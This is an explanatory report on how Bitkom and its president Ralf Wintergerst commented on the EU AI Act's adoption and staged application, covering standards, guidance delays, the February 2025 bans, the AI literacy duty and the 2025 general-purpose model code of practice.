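# Ralf Wintergerst and Bitkom on the adoption and phased application of the EU AI Act

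## Who Wintergerst and Bitkom are, and how the AI Act takes effect

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It binds companies directly in every member state. It became law on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were scheduled to start later, in stages up to August 2027. Ralf Wintergerst is president of Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry. He and his colleagues commented on the Act as the EU adopted it and as its parts began to apply. Throughout their statements, they complain that companies must meet duties before they have the technical standards, official guidance and supervisory authorities they need.

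### Wintergerst and Bitkom

Wintergerst runs Giesecke+Devrient, a security technology company in Munich. According to FF News, he joined in 1998 and became chief executive in 2016, after running the banknote business. He had sat on Bitkom's presidium, its top board, since 2019. On 20 June 2023, he won a unanimous vote to succeed Achim Berg as president (Bitkom, 2023). Berg had served the three terms that the association's statutes allow. A second unanimous vote on 24 June 2025 gave Wintergerst two more years (Bitkom, 2025). He still holds the post. The Deutscher Bundestag's lobby register entry for Bitkom, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists him as president in June 2026, and Bitkom's *COP31* (2026), a press release of 9 November on the UN climate conference, quotes him.

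Susanne Dehmel, a member of Bitkom's management, also made several of the association's statements on the AI Act, including those on the duties that applied from February 2025.

In its first transparency report, Bitkom (2025) counted 2,286 member companies at the end of 2024, including over 1,300 mid-sized firms. Together, the members employed more than two million people in Germany. Membership extends well beyond software and telecoms. According to Bitkom (2023), half the companies in the DAX 40, Germany's main share index, were members by June 2023. The association therefore represents both providers, the Act's term for companies that develop AI systems and sell them under their own name, and deployers, its term for companies that use such systems in their work.

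Bitkom's members include American technology companies, which join through their German subsidiaries because members need a seat or a branch in Germany. About 83% of members have their headquarters in Germany and 6.3%, or roughly 144 companies, in the United States. These US companies include some of the largest developers of AI. Bitkom's *Intellectual Property* committee page lists the German subsidiaries of Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and the head of Microsoft's German subsidiary sits on the presidium. Every full member has one vote whatever its size or fees, and Bitkom says its task is to represent the common interests of the German digital economy, not those of individual companies. Even so, when Bitkom comments on the rules for large AI models, some of its members are subject to those rules.

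Bitkom lobbies in Berlin and Brussels. According to its register entry, it spent between €5.15 million and €5.16 million on lobbying in 2025, with the equivalent of about 24 full-time staff. The entry lists 222 legislative projects, including the German law that implements the AI Act. Bitkom argues there that the Act can only succeed if Germany names its supervisory authorities quickly, and it asks the government not to use the scope for intervening in the market. It sent a twelve-page paper on the subject to the Chancellery and three ministries in March 2024, before the Act was final.

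### The risk tiers and the rules for general-purpose models

Most regulators around the world had responded to AI with ethics guidelines and recommendations. The EU chose binding rules instead, as the legal scholar Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. A company's obligations under these rules depend mainly on what its system is for.

The Act bans some practices outright, including social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour and then treats them badly in some unrelated part of life. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the AI omnibus, added a ban on systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent.

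The next tier is high-risk systems, which companies may sell only if the systems meet the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. A system falls into this tier if it serves one of the sensitive purposes in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, or if it belongs to a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under other EU law, as when software controls a safety function in a lift. The rules for the two groups have different starting dates.

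Below that tier, certain systems are subject to transparency duties. For example, the provider of a customer-service chatbot must design it so that people know they are dealing with a machine. The Act adds almost nothing for other systems, such as spam filters. The exception is the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which requires all providers and deployers to attend to what their staff know about AI, whatever the tier.

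Sorting systems by purpose works badly for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, because their developers cannot know every purpose in advance. The Act therefore has a separate chapter for these models. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, lists separate annexes on the documentation, the information for downstream companies and the criteria for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of such models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office, a body within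 the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other systems.

Both sets of rules can apply to the same product. If a small company builds a recruitment tool on a large language model from Google, Google has the duties for the model and the small company has those for the high-risk system.

### The timetable of 2024

Parliament and the member states' governments gave their final approval in spring 2024, and the text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July, as European Sources Online records. Entry into force followed on 1 August, but that date alone obliged companies to do nothing. The dates that mattered to them stand in Article 113, which Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024) reproduces in its original form by chapter number. Put into words, the plan was this:

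| Date | What begins under the text of 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force; no duties for companies yet |
| 2 February 2025 | The bans and the AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models; rules on supervisory authorities; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules: high-risk systems in Annex III, transparency duties, fines for providers of general-purpose models |
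| 2 August 2027 | High-risk AI in regulated products |

Governments had to name their national authorities by August 2025, a year before most of the high-risk duties applied, so that someone could answer questions and check compliance. Penalties took effect later than the duties. The bans applied for six months before the chapter on fines did, and providers of general-purpose models had a year between their first duties and the first possible fine. A company in breach during those intervals was still breaking the law, but misreading the rules carried less risk than the dates alone suggest.

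In 2026, the AI omnibus postponed the dates on which the high-risk rules apply, with the date for Annex III systems moving to 2 December 2027 (amended text in ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*).

### From a legal duty to something an engineer can check

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", which is too vague for an engineer to test. The vagueness is deliberate, and technical standards supply the detail. The European Ombudsman traces this approach to 1985, when the EU's "New Approach" limited product laws to essential requirements. On this point, *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* contrasts the AI Act, which is modelled on product safety law, with the EU's data protection law and its rules for online platforms.

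Turning the duty into a test takes several steps by different bodies. First, the Commission sends a formal request to the European standards organisations. Article 40 of the Act requires it to do so "without undue delay" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). The Commission made its first request in 2023, while the law was still being negotiated. It later had to revise the request to match the final text, according to a copy of the European Commission document. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for the standards to cover, including risk management, dataset quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

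Two of those organisations, CEN and CENELEC, then draft the standards through JTC 21, a joint committee for AI they set up in June 2021. Its members are experts from industry, academia and civil society who apply through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings and comment, but do not draft. This matters for Bitkom's complaint because the companies waiting for the standards can send people to help write them, so delay at this stage is not solely the work of Brussels officials. Bitkom itself counts promoting standardisation among its core activities.

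Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, with an annex that shows which clause answers which legal requirement. Only then does the standard bring a presumption of conformity, which means that a company following it counts as meeting the requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. Smith warns in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that practitioners often wrongly assume that any harmonised standard brings this presumption. A finished standard that the Commission has not yet cited does not shift the burden of proof, though it may still be excellent engineering advice.

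AI is also hard to standardise. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point to the randomness of AI systems' behaviour, their dependence on data and the immaturity of the methods for evaluating them. A standard for ladders can prescribe a load and a number of repetitions, but an AI system can pass a test on one group of people and fail it on another, and the same input may produce a different output the next day. Existing international standards fill only part of the gap. Many companies use ISO/IEC 42001 to manage AI, but the European Commission ordered a new standard because it found that the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system the Act requires.

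Companies also consult two other kinds of document, neither of which has the same force. The Commission issues *guidelines* to explain how it interprets the Act, for example where a ban begins and ends. They are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice may interpret the law differently. *Codes of practice* are voluntary and set out practical measures for meeting a particular set of duties. Independent experts wrote the code for general-purpose AI models in a process organised by the AI Office, and the Commission endorsed it. A provider may use that code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but signing it does not bring a presumption of conformity.

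"Missing guidance" therefore refers to different documents at different dates. Companies wanted guidelines for the bans of February 2025 and mainly the code of practice for the general-purpose model duties of that August. For the high-risk duties, the problem is the lack of standards.

### An example: software that screens CVs

Suppose a company with forty employees sells a program that ranks job applicants based on their applications. Annex III covers software that filters applications and evaluates candidates, so the program is high-risk and the company is its provider. The employer who buys the program is the deployer and has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning a competent person to oversee it.

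Before the company may sell the program, the high-risk rules require it to show that it has a process for finding and reducing risks, such as a ranking that penalises women who took time off to raise children. Its training and test data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", and it must have examined them for bias. The program has to keep logs, and a recruiter must be able to understand a ranking and overrule it. The company must also show that the program is accurate enough for its purpose and reasonably secure against manipulation. It must record all this in technical documentation, and it also needs a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the program after sale.

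The Act lets providers of recruitment software carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no outside body tests the product. The provider then signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the product and enters it in an EU database. An authority may look at the file years later.

With cited standards, its engineers would know how to document where the data came from and which kinds of test to run. If they followed the standards properly, the authority would have to show that the program fell short. A standard might still not specify how large a difference in error rates between men and women is tolerable, but it would at least give the engineers a way to measure the difference and justify the limit they chose.

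The same duties apply without standards. The company must decide for itself what "sufficiently representative" means, for example for applicants over 55, and write down why. It can borrow from international standards, hire consultants or wait to see what larger competitors do. Adam Leon Smith describes such alternatives as more complex and more costly, and the cost is harder to bear for a company of forty people than for a corporation with a legal department. Under Article 41, the Commission may, on certain conditions, write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. Unless it does, the company runs the risk that an authority will later disagree with its reasoning. For a company of this size, the maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is lower.

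## Statements on the Act's adoption, November 2023 to September 2024

### The dispute over general-purpose models

In November 2023, the European Parliament, the member states and the Commission were close to agreeing on the AI Act but still disagreed about general-purpose AI models, then often called foundation models. One proposal would have set tiered rules, with stricter duties for larger models. France, Germany and Italy objected. On 18 November they circulated a paper asking for a code of conduct instead of rules in the law itself, as Agence Europe reported in *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) quotes them as calling this "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". According to TechInformed, the three governments argued that the risks come from how people apply AI, not from the technology.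 Under their proposal, developers would have had to draw up "model cards" with information about their models.

Wintergerst sided with the three governments five days later. In Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), a press release of 23 November about a possible delay to the Act, he asked for "thoroughness before speed" and called the tiered rules a wrong turn. He argued that a model's size does not show how risky it is, and that its provider can neither foresee nor fully prevent the effects of the applications others build on it. He therefore supported what he called "regulated self-regulation".

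He explained the idea on 5 December, in Bitkom's *Europa vor entscheidender Weichenstellung bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2023). Companies, researchers, associations and civil society would write the standards together. The standards could be quite specific, for example on technical documentation or safety, and the group could revise them as the technology changed. He argued that fixed rules in the Act would soon be out of date.

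His point about foreseeing uses is right but incomplete. A small company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model usually cannot inspect the training data or repair a flaw in the model. If all the duties attach to the application, some fall on a company that cannot meet them. The European Parliament had a different objection. It considered the technology too important for companies to govern on their own initiative, according to Silicon UK's *EU Countries Endorse AI Act, Due Next Month*. Bitkom had members on both sides of this question.

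The final Act has the tiers that Wintergerst opposed, although it separates them by the computation used in training, which is not quite the same as size. His objection still applies, because the amount of computation does not show how people will use a model. But the threshold is less rigid than he feared, since Article 51 allows the Commission to change it. The duties are set in law, and self-regulation remains only in the voluntary code of practice.

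Bernhard Rohleder, Bitkom's chief executive, made the association's harshest comment on this outcome on 9 December, the morning after the negotiators reached their deal. He called the deal a political "shop-window success" at the expense of business and society (Bitkom, 2023). He welcomed the codes of practice but complained that they covered only a small part of the requirements and that most of the rest were fixed in the law.

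### From the German government's approval to entry into force

The deal still needed the approval of the member states, and Germany's coalition government hesitated. Silicon UK reported that the government was ready to agree only after the liberal FDP, one of the coalition parties, dropped its objections over red tape. On 30 January 2024, in a statement from Bitkom (2024), Wintergerst said Germany's expected approval should end the *Hängepartie*, a German term for a matter left unresolved. He thought the Act could improve legal certainty for companies, but that this depended above all on how the EU and national authorities interpreted and applied it.

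Susanne Dehmel was more sceptical three days later. The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the text on 2 February, according to a German justice ministry press release that ZEVEDI (2024), a digitalisation research centre, quotes in a podcast. In Bitkom's *Umsetzung des AI Acts entscheidet über Europas Chancen bei KI* (2024), published that day, Dehmel said the Act in its current form would "hardly" provide more legal certainty and that some requirements duplicated or even contradicted existing rules for medical devices and machinery. Where the rules contradict each other, manufacturers would have to satisfy both, and guidance on the AI Act alone would not resolve the conflict.

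In the same press release, Bitkom said that since negotiations began in April 2021 it had supported the Act's aim of strengthening trust in AI, a narrow high-risk category, and the use of industry standards to fill in the details. In its view, the compromise fell short of what it wanted on both the high-risk category and the standards.

Parliament approved the Act on 13 March with 523 votes in favour, 46 against and 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Bitkom published its comment the same day but worded it as if the vote was still to come, saying that Parliament "intends" to approve the Act. In the comment (Bitkom, 2024), Wintergerst said the Act left "many decisive questions open". He wanted the AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act, to start work quickly to prevent a patchwork of national rules in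 Europe. He asked the AI Office to keep the requirements for general-purpose models practical and light on bureaucracy.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the Act on 21 May. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Minutes* (2024) record Hungary's votes against three energy laws on the same list, but no vote against the AI Act. Agence Europe's *EU Council officially adopts AI Act* (2024) calls the approval unanimous. Bitkom again published its comment that day, writing that the member states "want to" adopt the Act, although its headline already said the Act was clearing the last hurdle.

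Wintergerst made more specific requests in Bitkom's *AI Act nimmt letzte Hürde* (2024). He asked the German government to draft an implementing law "so that companies know what to expect", and to settle which central authority would supervise the Act and how much staff and money it would get. He wanted the Commission to get the AI Office working, because the duties for general-purpose models were due to start in mid-2025. He also asked the authorities to give companies practical help. A month later, on 21 June, Bitkom entered its campaign for a workable implementing law in the Bundestag's lobby register, as its *Einführung eines praxistauglichen Durchführungsgesetzes zum AI Act* (2025) shows.

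On 31 July, the day before the Act entered into force, Wintergerst said that putting it into practice must not become a *Hängepartie* for companies, using the chess term he had applied in January to the politicians' dispute. The statement (Bitkom, 2024) repeats the requests of May and adds to them. He said that, as well as a central authority, Germany needed a clear division of responsibilities among the bodies that monitor the market and those that assess products. He also asked that regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can develop and test AI under an authority's supervision, suit start-ups and small and medium-sized companies.

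The subheading of the 31 July statement misleadingly said that the new rules would apply "from tomorrow". The Act entered into force on 1 August, but its rules did not yet apply. Wintergerst's inconsistent descriptions of the AI Office are also misleading. In March he called it "newly established", but in May and July he asked the Commission to set up the "announced" office.

The complaint about missing authorities also came early. Germany was not late in July 2024, because governments had until August 2025 to name them. But the Act's bans were due to apply half a year before that deadline. Wintergerst was pointing to this gap in the timetable, which a government could close only by naming its authorities sooner than the law required.

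### The comparison with the GDPR

Bitkom's speakers repeatedly cited the "mistakes" of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that has applied since May 2018, but they did not always mean the same ones. In November 2023, Wintergerst meant vague law, saying that companies still faced legal uncertainty after five years. Dehmel in February 2024 and Wintergerst in March criticised Germany. Dehmel said the country had used its scope for intervening in the market "to the limits of what is permissible", and Wintergerst warned the government against lacing the national "regulatory corset" too tightly. In September, Wintergerst said supervisory authorities must not only inspect and punish companies but above all help them.

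The criticism of Germany depends on how much each law leaves to the member states. Like the AI Act, the GDPR binds companies directly, but it allows national rules on many points. For instance, Article 88 lets member states write more specific rules on employees' data, and Article 8 lets them choose an age from 13 to 16 at which children can consent to online services. They can also require more companies to appoint a data protection officer than the GDPR does. Germany generally requires one once at least 20 people in a company regularly process personal data by computer. It also divides the supervision of most private companies among its states' authorities, so two companies with the same question may get different answers.

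The AI Act leaves member states less room. The European Commission described that room in *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zum Fragenkatalog zur Vorbereitung der Sitzung des Digitalausschusses* (2024), its written answers for a Bundestag hearing on 15 May. Each state largely decides how to organise its authorities and must set up at least one sandbox. A state may pass stricter laws on the use of facial recognition and similar techniques to identify people after the event. It may also protect workers better than the Act does when their employers use AI. The Commission added that such laws should deal with the use of AI systems and should not set requirements for the systems as products. General-purpose models are a matter for the EU alone.

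The company that sells software to rank job applicants should therefore not face a separate German technical test. Germany could, however, give employers who use the software extra duties towards their staff. A German authority could also interpret "sufficiently representative" training data more strictly than a Spanish authority would, even though both apply the same wording. So the comparison with the GDPR is persuasive on interpretation and supervision, but weaker on additional national rules for products.

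Bitkom's fear of a patchwork had some basis in what governments said when they adopted the Act. France and Austria both voted for the text but wanted to take it in different directions. In statements included in the Council's minutes, France asked for implementation that favours innovation and for updates as technology advances, especially to the criteria for classifying general-purpose models. Austria argued that the Act should have banned more, including emotion recognition and the use of biometric data to sort people into categories.

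### Other reactions in Germany

The KI Bundesverband, an association of around 450 German AI companies, shared many of Bitkom's concerns but was readier to accept the Act. In January, KI Bundesverband (2024) said it was surprised that the government was still hesitating. It disliked parts of the text, particularly the definition of AI, but asked whether the Act's failure might do more damage. With the European elections approaching, a delay could have left companies in uncertainty for months. Wintergerst had put thoroughness before speed in November, whereas the smaller association now saw delay itself as harmful.

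In *Plenarabstimmung des AI Acts im Europaparlament* (2024), KI Bundesverband responded to Parliament's vote by calling the Act a compromise with "acceptable elements" that could still turn into a "bureaucratic monster". Its chairman, Jörg Bienert, warned against Germany setting stricter standards than its neighbours, much as Wintergerst did on the same day. On 21 May, in *Annahme des AI Acts durch den Rat der Europäischen Union* (2024), the association said its members now had broad clarity about the coming rules, whereas Dehmel had expected the text to add hardly any legal certainty.

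The KI Bundesverband also listed technical standards among the open questions, along with the supervisory structure and the sandboxes. Wintergerst's statements of March, May and July concentrated on authorities, guidelines and the German law, and did not mention standards. In spring 2024, there was still some reason to expect the standards in time, because the Commission told the Bundestag that the European standards organisations had to develop them by the end of April 2025, more than a year before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply.

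Civil-society groups, by contrast, criticised the Act as too weak. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi (2024) said in *EU Parliament votes on AI Act* that the Act had "glaring loopholes". They considered its limits on facial recognition minimal and criticised the exemptions for national security, the police and migration authorities. AlgorithmWatch and 16 other organisations called on the German government to use its leeway to ban biometric mass surveillance without exceptions.

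Bitkom had instead asked the government to use its leeway sparingly. The two demands conflict less than they seem to, because AlgorithmWatch was mainly concerned with surveillance in public spaces and Bitkom with the burden on companies that develop or use AI. A government could ban such surveillance without affecting most of Bitkom's members. Bitkom's conflict with the trade unions was more direct. Yasmin Fahimi, who chairs the German Trade Union Confederation, asked the government for "an intelligent AI legal framework for good work", according to a round-up of reactions by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Such a framework would regulate employers' use of AI, where the Act does leave Germany room to go further.

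### The survey of September 2024

On 9 September 2024, Bitkom published *Jedes vierte Unternehmen beschäftigt sich mit dem AI Act*, with figures on how far companies had got with the Act. Its research arm had telephoned 602 companies in Germany with at least 20 employees, a sample Bitkom describes as representative of the whole economy.

| Companies' dealings with the AI Act | Share |
|---|---|
| Had looked at it intensively | 3% |
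| Were looking at it | 21% |
| Intended to look at it | 29% |
| Did not intend to look at it | 16% |
| Had never heard of it | 24% |

The first two groups make up the 24% that, in Bitkom's words, had dealt with the Act. About 18 of the companies surveyed had done so intensively. With a sample this size, the larger shares could be off by three or four percentage points in either direction by chance.

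Bitkom opened the press release by saying that the Act had applied since the beginning of August and that only about a quarter of companies had dealt with it "so far". But the interviews took place between early June and late July, before the Act entered into force. Some companies that had never heard of the Act when interviewed may well have heard of it by September, when the results came out.

The companies had more favourable expectations of the Act than Bitkom's leadership did. Among them, 62% said it would bring legal certainty to the development and use of AI, and 53% thought it would increase trust. However, 45% feared that it would hinder the development of AI in Europe, and 41% that it would hinder its use. At least some companies must have expected both legal certainty and obstacles, which is consistent because a rule can be clear and still expensive to follow. The 62% figure is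 hard to reconcile with what Dehmel predicted in February, but it is weak evidence against her forecast because few of these companies had studied the Act closely. Bitkom does not say whether it put these questions to the companies that had never heard of the Act.

In Bitkom's survey, 69% of companies said they needed help dealing with the Act. Wintergerst used this figure to argue for authorities that advise companies, and he also told companies to start early. He pointed out that the Act binds them even if they only use standard AI products or if employees use AI without the company's knowledge. The survey does not show what kind of help the companies wanted. For example, it does not distinguish a company that has never heard of the Act and needs someone to explain it from a developer of high-risk systems that needs technical standards.

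## The first duties apply: February and August 2025

Companies had to meet the AI Act's first duties in two rounds, in February and August 2025. The EU published its main guidance for the February duties after they took effect, and that for the August duties about three weeks before.

| Duty | Applies from | Main EU guidance | Enforcement from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | 2 February 2025 | Commission guidelines, 4 February 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
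| AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Commission questions and answers, 7 May 2025 | August 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Code of practice, 10 July 2025 | 2 August 2026 |

### The bans of February 2025

On 2 February 2025, eight practices became illegal throughout the EU. Companies may not sell or use AI that leads people into seriously harmful decisions by manipulating them or by exploiting their age, disability or poverty. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a toy that encourages children to take on dangerous challenges. The Act also bans social scoring, predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile or personality alone, and building facial recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's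 emotions, and nobody may use it to deduce a person's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data. The eighth ban restricts live facial recognition by the police in public places. The AI omnibus added two more bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

A practice breaches a ban only if it meets all of that ban's conditions, so a ban can cover one system but not a similar one. Fraud detection may be lawful if it has a legitimate purpose, uses relevant data and leads to proportionate outcomes, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which summarises the Commission's guidelines. But in one of the Bundesnetzagentur's examples, a welfare agency breaches the ban on social scoring by estimating the likelihood of fraud from unrelated data such as skin colour.

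On Friday 31 January, two days before the bans applied, Susanne Dehmel said for Bitkom that politicians had set companies demanding requirements and tight deadlines but had "not done their homework". The Commission was due to publish its guidelines on the bans and on the definition of AI that day. Dehmel said companies with borderline systems would therefore learn on Friday whether they could keep them on the market or had to withdraw them over the weekend.

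The Commission published its guidelines on the bans on Tuesday 4 February (European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025)). Observers had been expecting them for several days, according to Agence Europe. The guidelines on the definition of AI followed on 6 February (European Commission's *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025)). A company with an older statistical program needed these to judge whether the Act covered that program.

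The Commission's own cover note supports Dehmel's complaint, as it describes clarity as "essential" for providers and deployers because the bans already applied (European Commission, 2025). The February text was also only a draft until the Commission formally adopted it in July. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, it has been available in all official EU languages since 29 July.

However, the weekend deadline was less dangerous than Dehmel made it sound. Companies had been able to read the text of the bans in the Official Journal since July 2024. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices* points out that companies could be fined for breaching the bans only from 2 August 2025, by up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They therefore had almost six months with the guidelines before they risked a fine under the Act.

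They still faced risk during those months. The day before Dehmel's statement, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) had published an explanation of the new rules, *KI-VO Diese Pflichten und Verbote gelten ab Februar 2025* (2025). The authority warned that data protection authorities could also act against banned practices, because processing personal data for such practices is never lawful under data protection law.

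### A borderline case: anger on the telephone

On 31 January 2025, managers of a call centre using software to infer from people's voices whether they are angry would have had only the wording of the Act to guide them. The Act bans AI that infers a person's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons.

If the software tracks staff anger, the wording is clear enough, and the call centre has to stop using it. The wording is less clear if the software tracks customers' anger, because a customer is also a person and the call centre is a workplace. A cautious company might have switched the software off that weekend. The following Tuesday, it could have read in the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* that the ban does not cover tracking customers, for example to help employees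 cope with angry callers. Such software still counts as high-risk.

The guidelines also allow a call centre to analyse its employees' emotions for their own training. The results must not reach the human resources department or affect assessments, promotions or the working relationship in any other way. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, notes that this exception appears nowhere in the Act or its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles. Since the guidelines are not binding, a court could reject the exception.

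The blog illustrates the exception with a sales team. Software scores the team's calls, including how enthusiastic each employee sounds, while the company ranks the team on a monthly leaderboard and pays commission. If an employee with poor results went to court, the employer might struggle to prove that it had used the emotion scores only for training and that they had not influenced pay or promotion.

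The guidelines left some questions open. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, it is unclear whether the ban covers a program that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions. It also criticises the guidelines for dealing only superficially with systems that pick up customers and employees together. This matters for call centres, where both voices are on the same call. The ban clearly covers inferring an employee's anger from how they type, because typing patterns are biometric data, but, oddly, it does not cover inferring it from what they write.

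The example supports Dehmel's point that the bans also cover uses that are not plainly objectionable. The guidelines clarified the position on two common uses of the software, which a company could not safely have worked out from the law alone. But a use that the AI Act permits may still break other rules. In 2022, the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had breached the GDPR by using AI to recognise the emotions of customers and employees, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions in voices. The call centre would have needed data protection advice whatever the Commission published.

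### The AI literacy duty

The second duty of February 2025 affects far more companies. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets the original wording of Article 4 beside the new wording. The original required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy", but only "to their best extent". The duty covered their staff and others who operate AI for them, such as contractors. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its opportunities and risks.

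In the January statement, Dehmel said it was unclear when a company had done enough. Germany had not set up a supervisory authority that companies could ask, and the EU had not issued specific instructions either. She nevertheless advised companies to use the deadline as an occasion to train their staff. She said companies "must ensure" sufficient literacy, which is stricter than the law because it leaves out the words "to their best extent".

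To help companies, the Commission held a webinar on 20 February and collected examples of their training programmes in a public repository. On 7 May, three months after the duty began to apply, it published answers to common questions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published AI literacy guidelines*. These answers, in the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, set out the minimum steps. A company should make sure its staff have a general understanding of AI, consider whether it develops AI or only uses it, consider the risks of its particular systems, and base its measures on that analysis and on what its staff already know.

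The Commission also said that a company whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements must tell them about risks such as invented facts. The company does not have to test their knowledge, obtain certificates or appoint an AI officer, but asking employees to read a system's instructions is often not enough.

The answers do not specify how much training is sufficient, and a company that copies an example from the repository is not presumed to comply. The Commission defended this as flexibility, with good reason. A recruiter who relies on software to rank applicants needs to know how such a ranking can go wrong, while a colleague who translates emails with a chatbot needs to know much less. Earlier guidance would have shown companies how to start, but it could hardly have given them a fixed threshold. By July, the Bundesnetzagentur had also set up an "AI Service Desk" where small and medium-sized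 companies in Germany could ask questions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU AI Act key compliance considerations ahead of August 2025*.

Wintergerst himself took up the duty on 15 September 2025, when he presented Bitkom's *Durchbruch bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), a survey of 604 companies with at least 20 employees. He said every company should train its staff in AI, and that companies using AI were "even obliged to do so by the AI Act". The companies reported the following:

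| AI training offered | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| To all employees | 8% |
| To most employees | 21% |
| To selected employees | 25% |
| None | 43% |

The survey does not show that 43% of companies were breaking the law. Only 36% of those surveyed used AI, and the duty applies to the rest only if they develop it. Bitkom does not break down the training figures by use of AI, so it is unclear how many companies with the duty were neglecting it. The duty also covers only people who deal with AI systems, so a company does not have to train everyone. Wintergerst's wording was slightly too strong, because the Act requires "measures" and leaves their form to the company. Still, few companies were following his advice to train the whole workforce.

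The AI omnibus has since softened the duty. Since 27 July 2026, companies have had to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, as Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) explains. Under the new text, they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply, which is close to what Dehmel had found missing.

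The stricter wording was removed about a week before national authorities were due to start enforcing the duty in early August 2026. While it applied, a person harmed by badly trained staff might have sued under national law. Companies still have a reason to keep records. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends this in *AI literacy* because a lack of literacy can count as a breach of a company's duty of care, especially if someone comes to harm.

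### The general-purpose model duties of August 2025

The duties that began on 2 August 2025 apply to far fewer companies, those that provide general-purpose AI models. According to *KI-Verordnung nimmt Anbieter in die Pflicht* (2025) by Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), the duties cover documentation, information for other companies, copyright and training data. The documentation has to show how the provider developed, trained and evaluated the model.

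Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the models.

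Providers had to comply immediately for models they placed on the market from 2 August 2025 but have until 2 August 2027 for older ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Ein bedeutender Schritt in der KI-Regulierung* (2025). Fines for breaches became possible on 2 August 2026, a date that Bitkom's *Ab Sonntag greifen weitere Regeln des AI Acts* (2026) also gives.

The code of practice was supposed to show providers how to comply. It was due by 2 May 2025 (Frank, 2025, *GPAI-Start 2. August 2025*), but the Commission published it on 10 July, leaving providers 23 days with the final text instead of three months. In that time they had to decide whether to sign it. Latham & Watkins explain that providers who did not sign had to show the Commission another suitable way of complying, which it would assess separately.

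The delay probably hurt large developers less than these dates suggest. More than 1,000 companies, organisations and other interested parties had contributed proposals, and anyone who followed the drafts knew roughly what to expect. Providers then had another year before they could be fined. The short notice was harder on a company that had not taken part and wanted to release a new model that August.

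### Bitkom's verdict on the code of practice

Wintergerst is not known to have commented on the start of the general-purpose duties. Dehmel again spoke for the association in Bitkom's press release *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025), issued on the day the code appeared. In the release, Bitkom called the code an opportunity for legal certainty and did not complain about the delay. It said the code was simpler than the first drafts, closer to the wording of the Act and easier for companies to apply.

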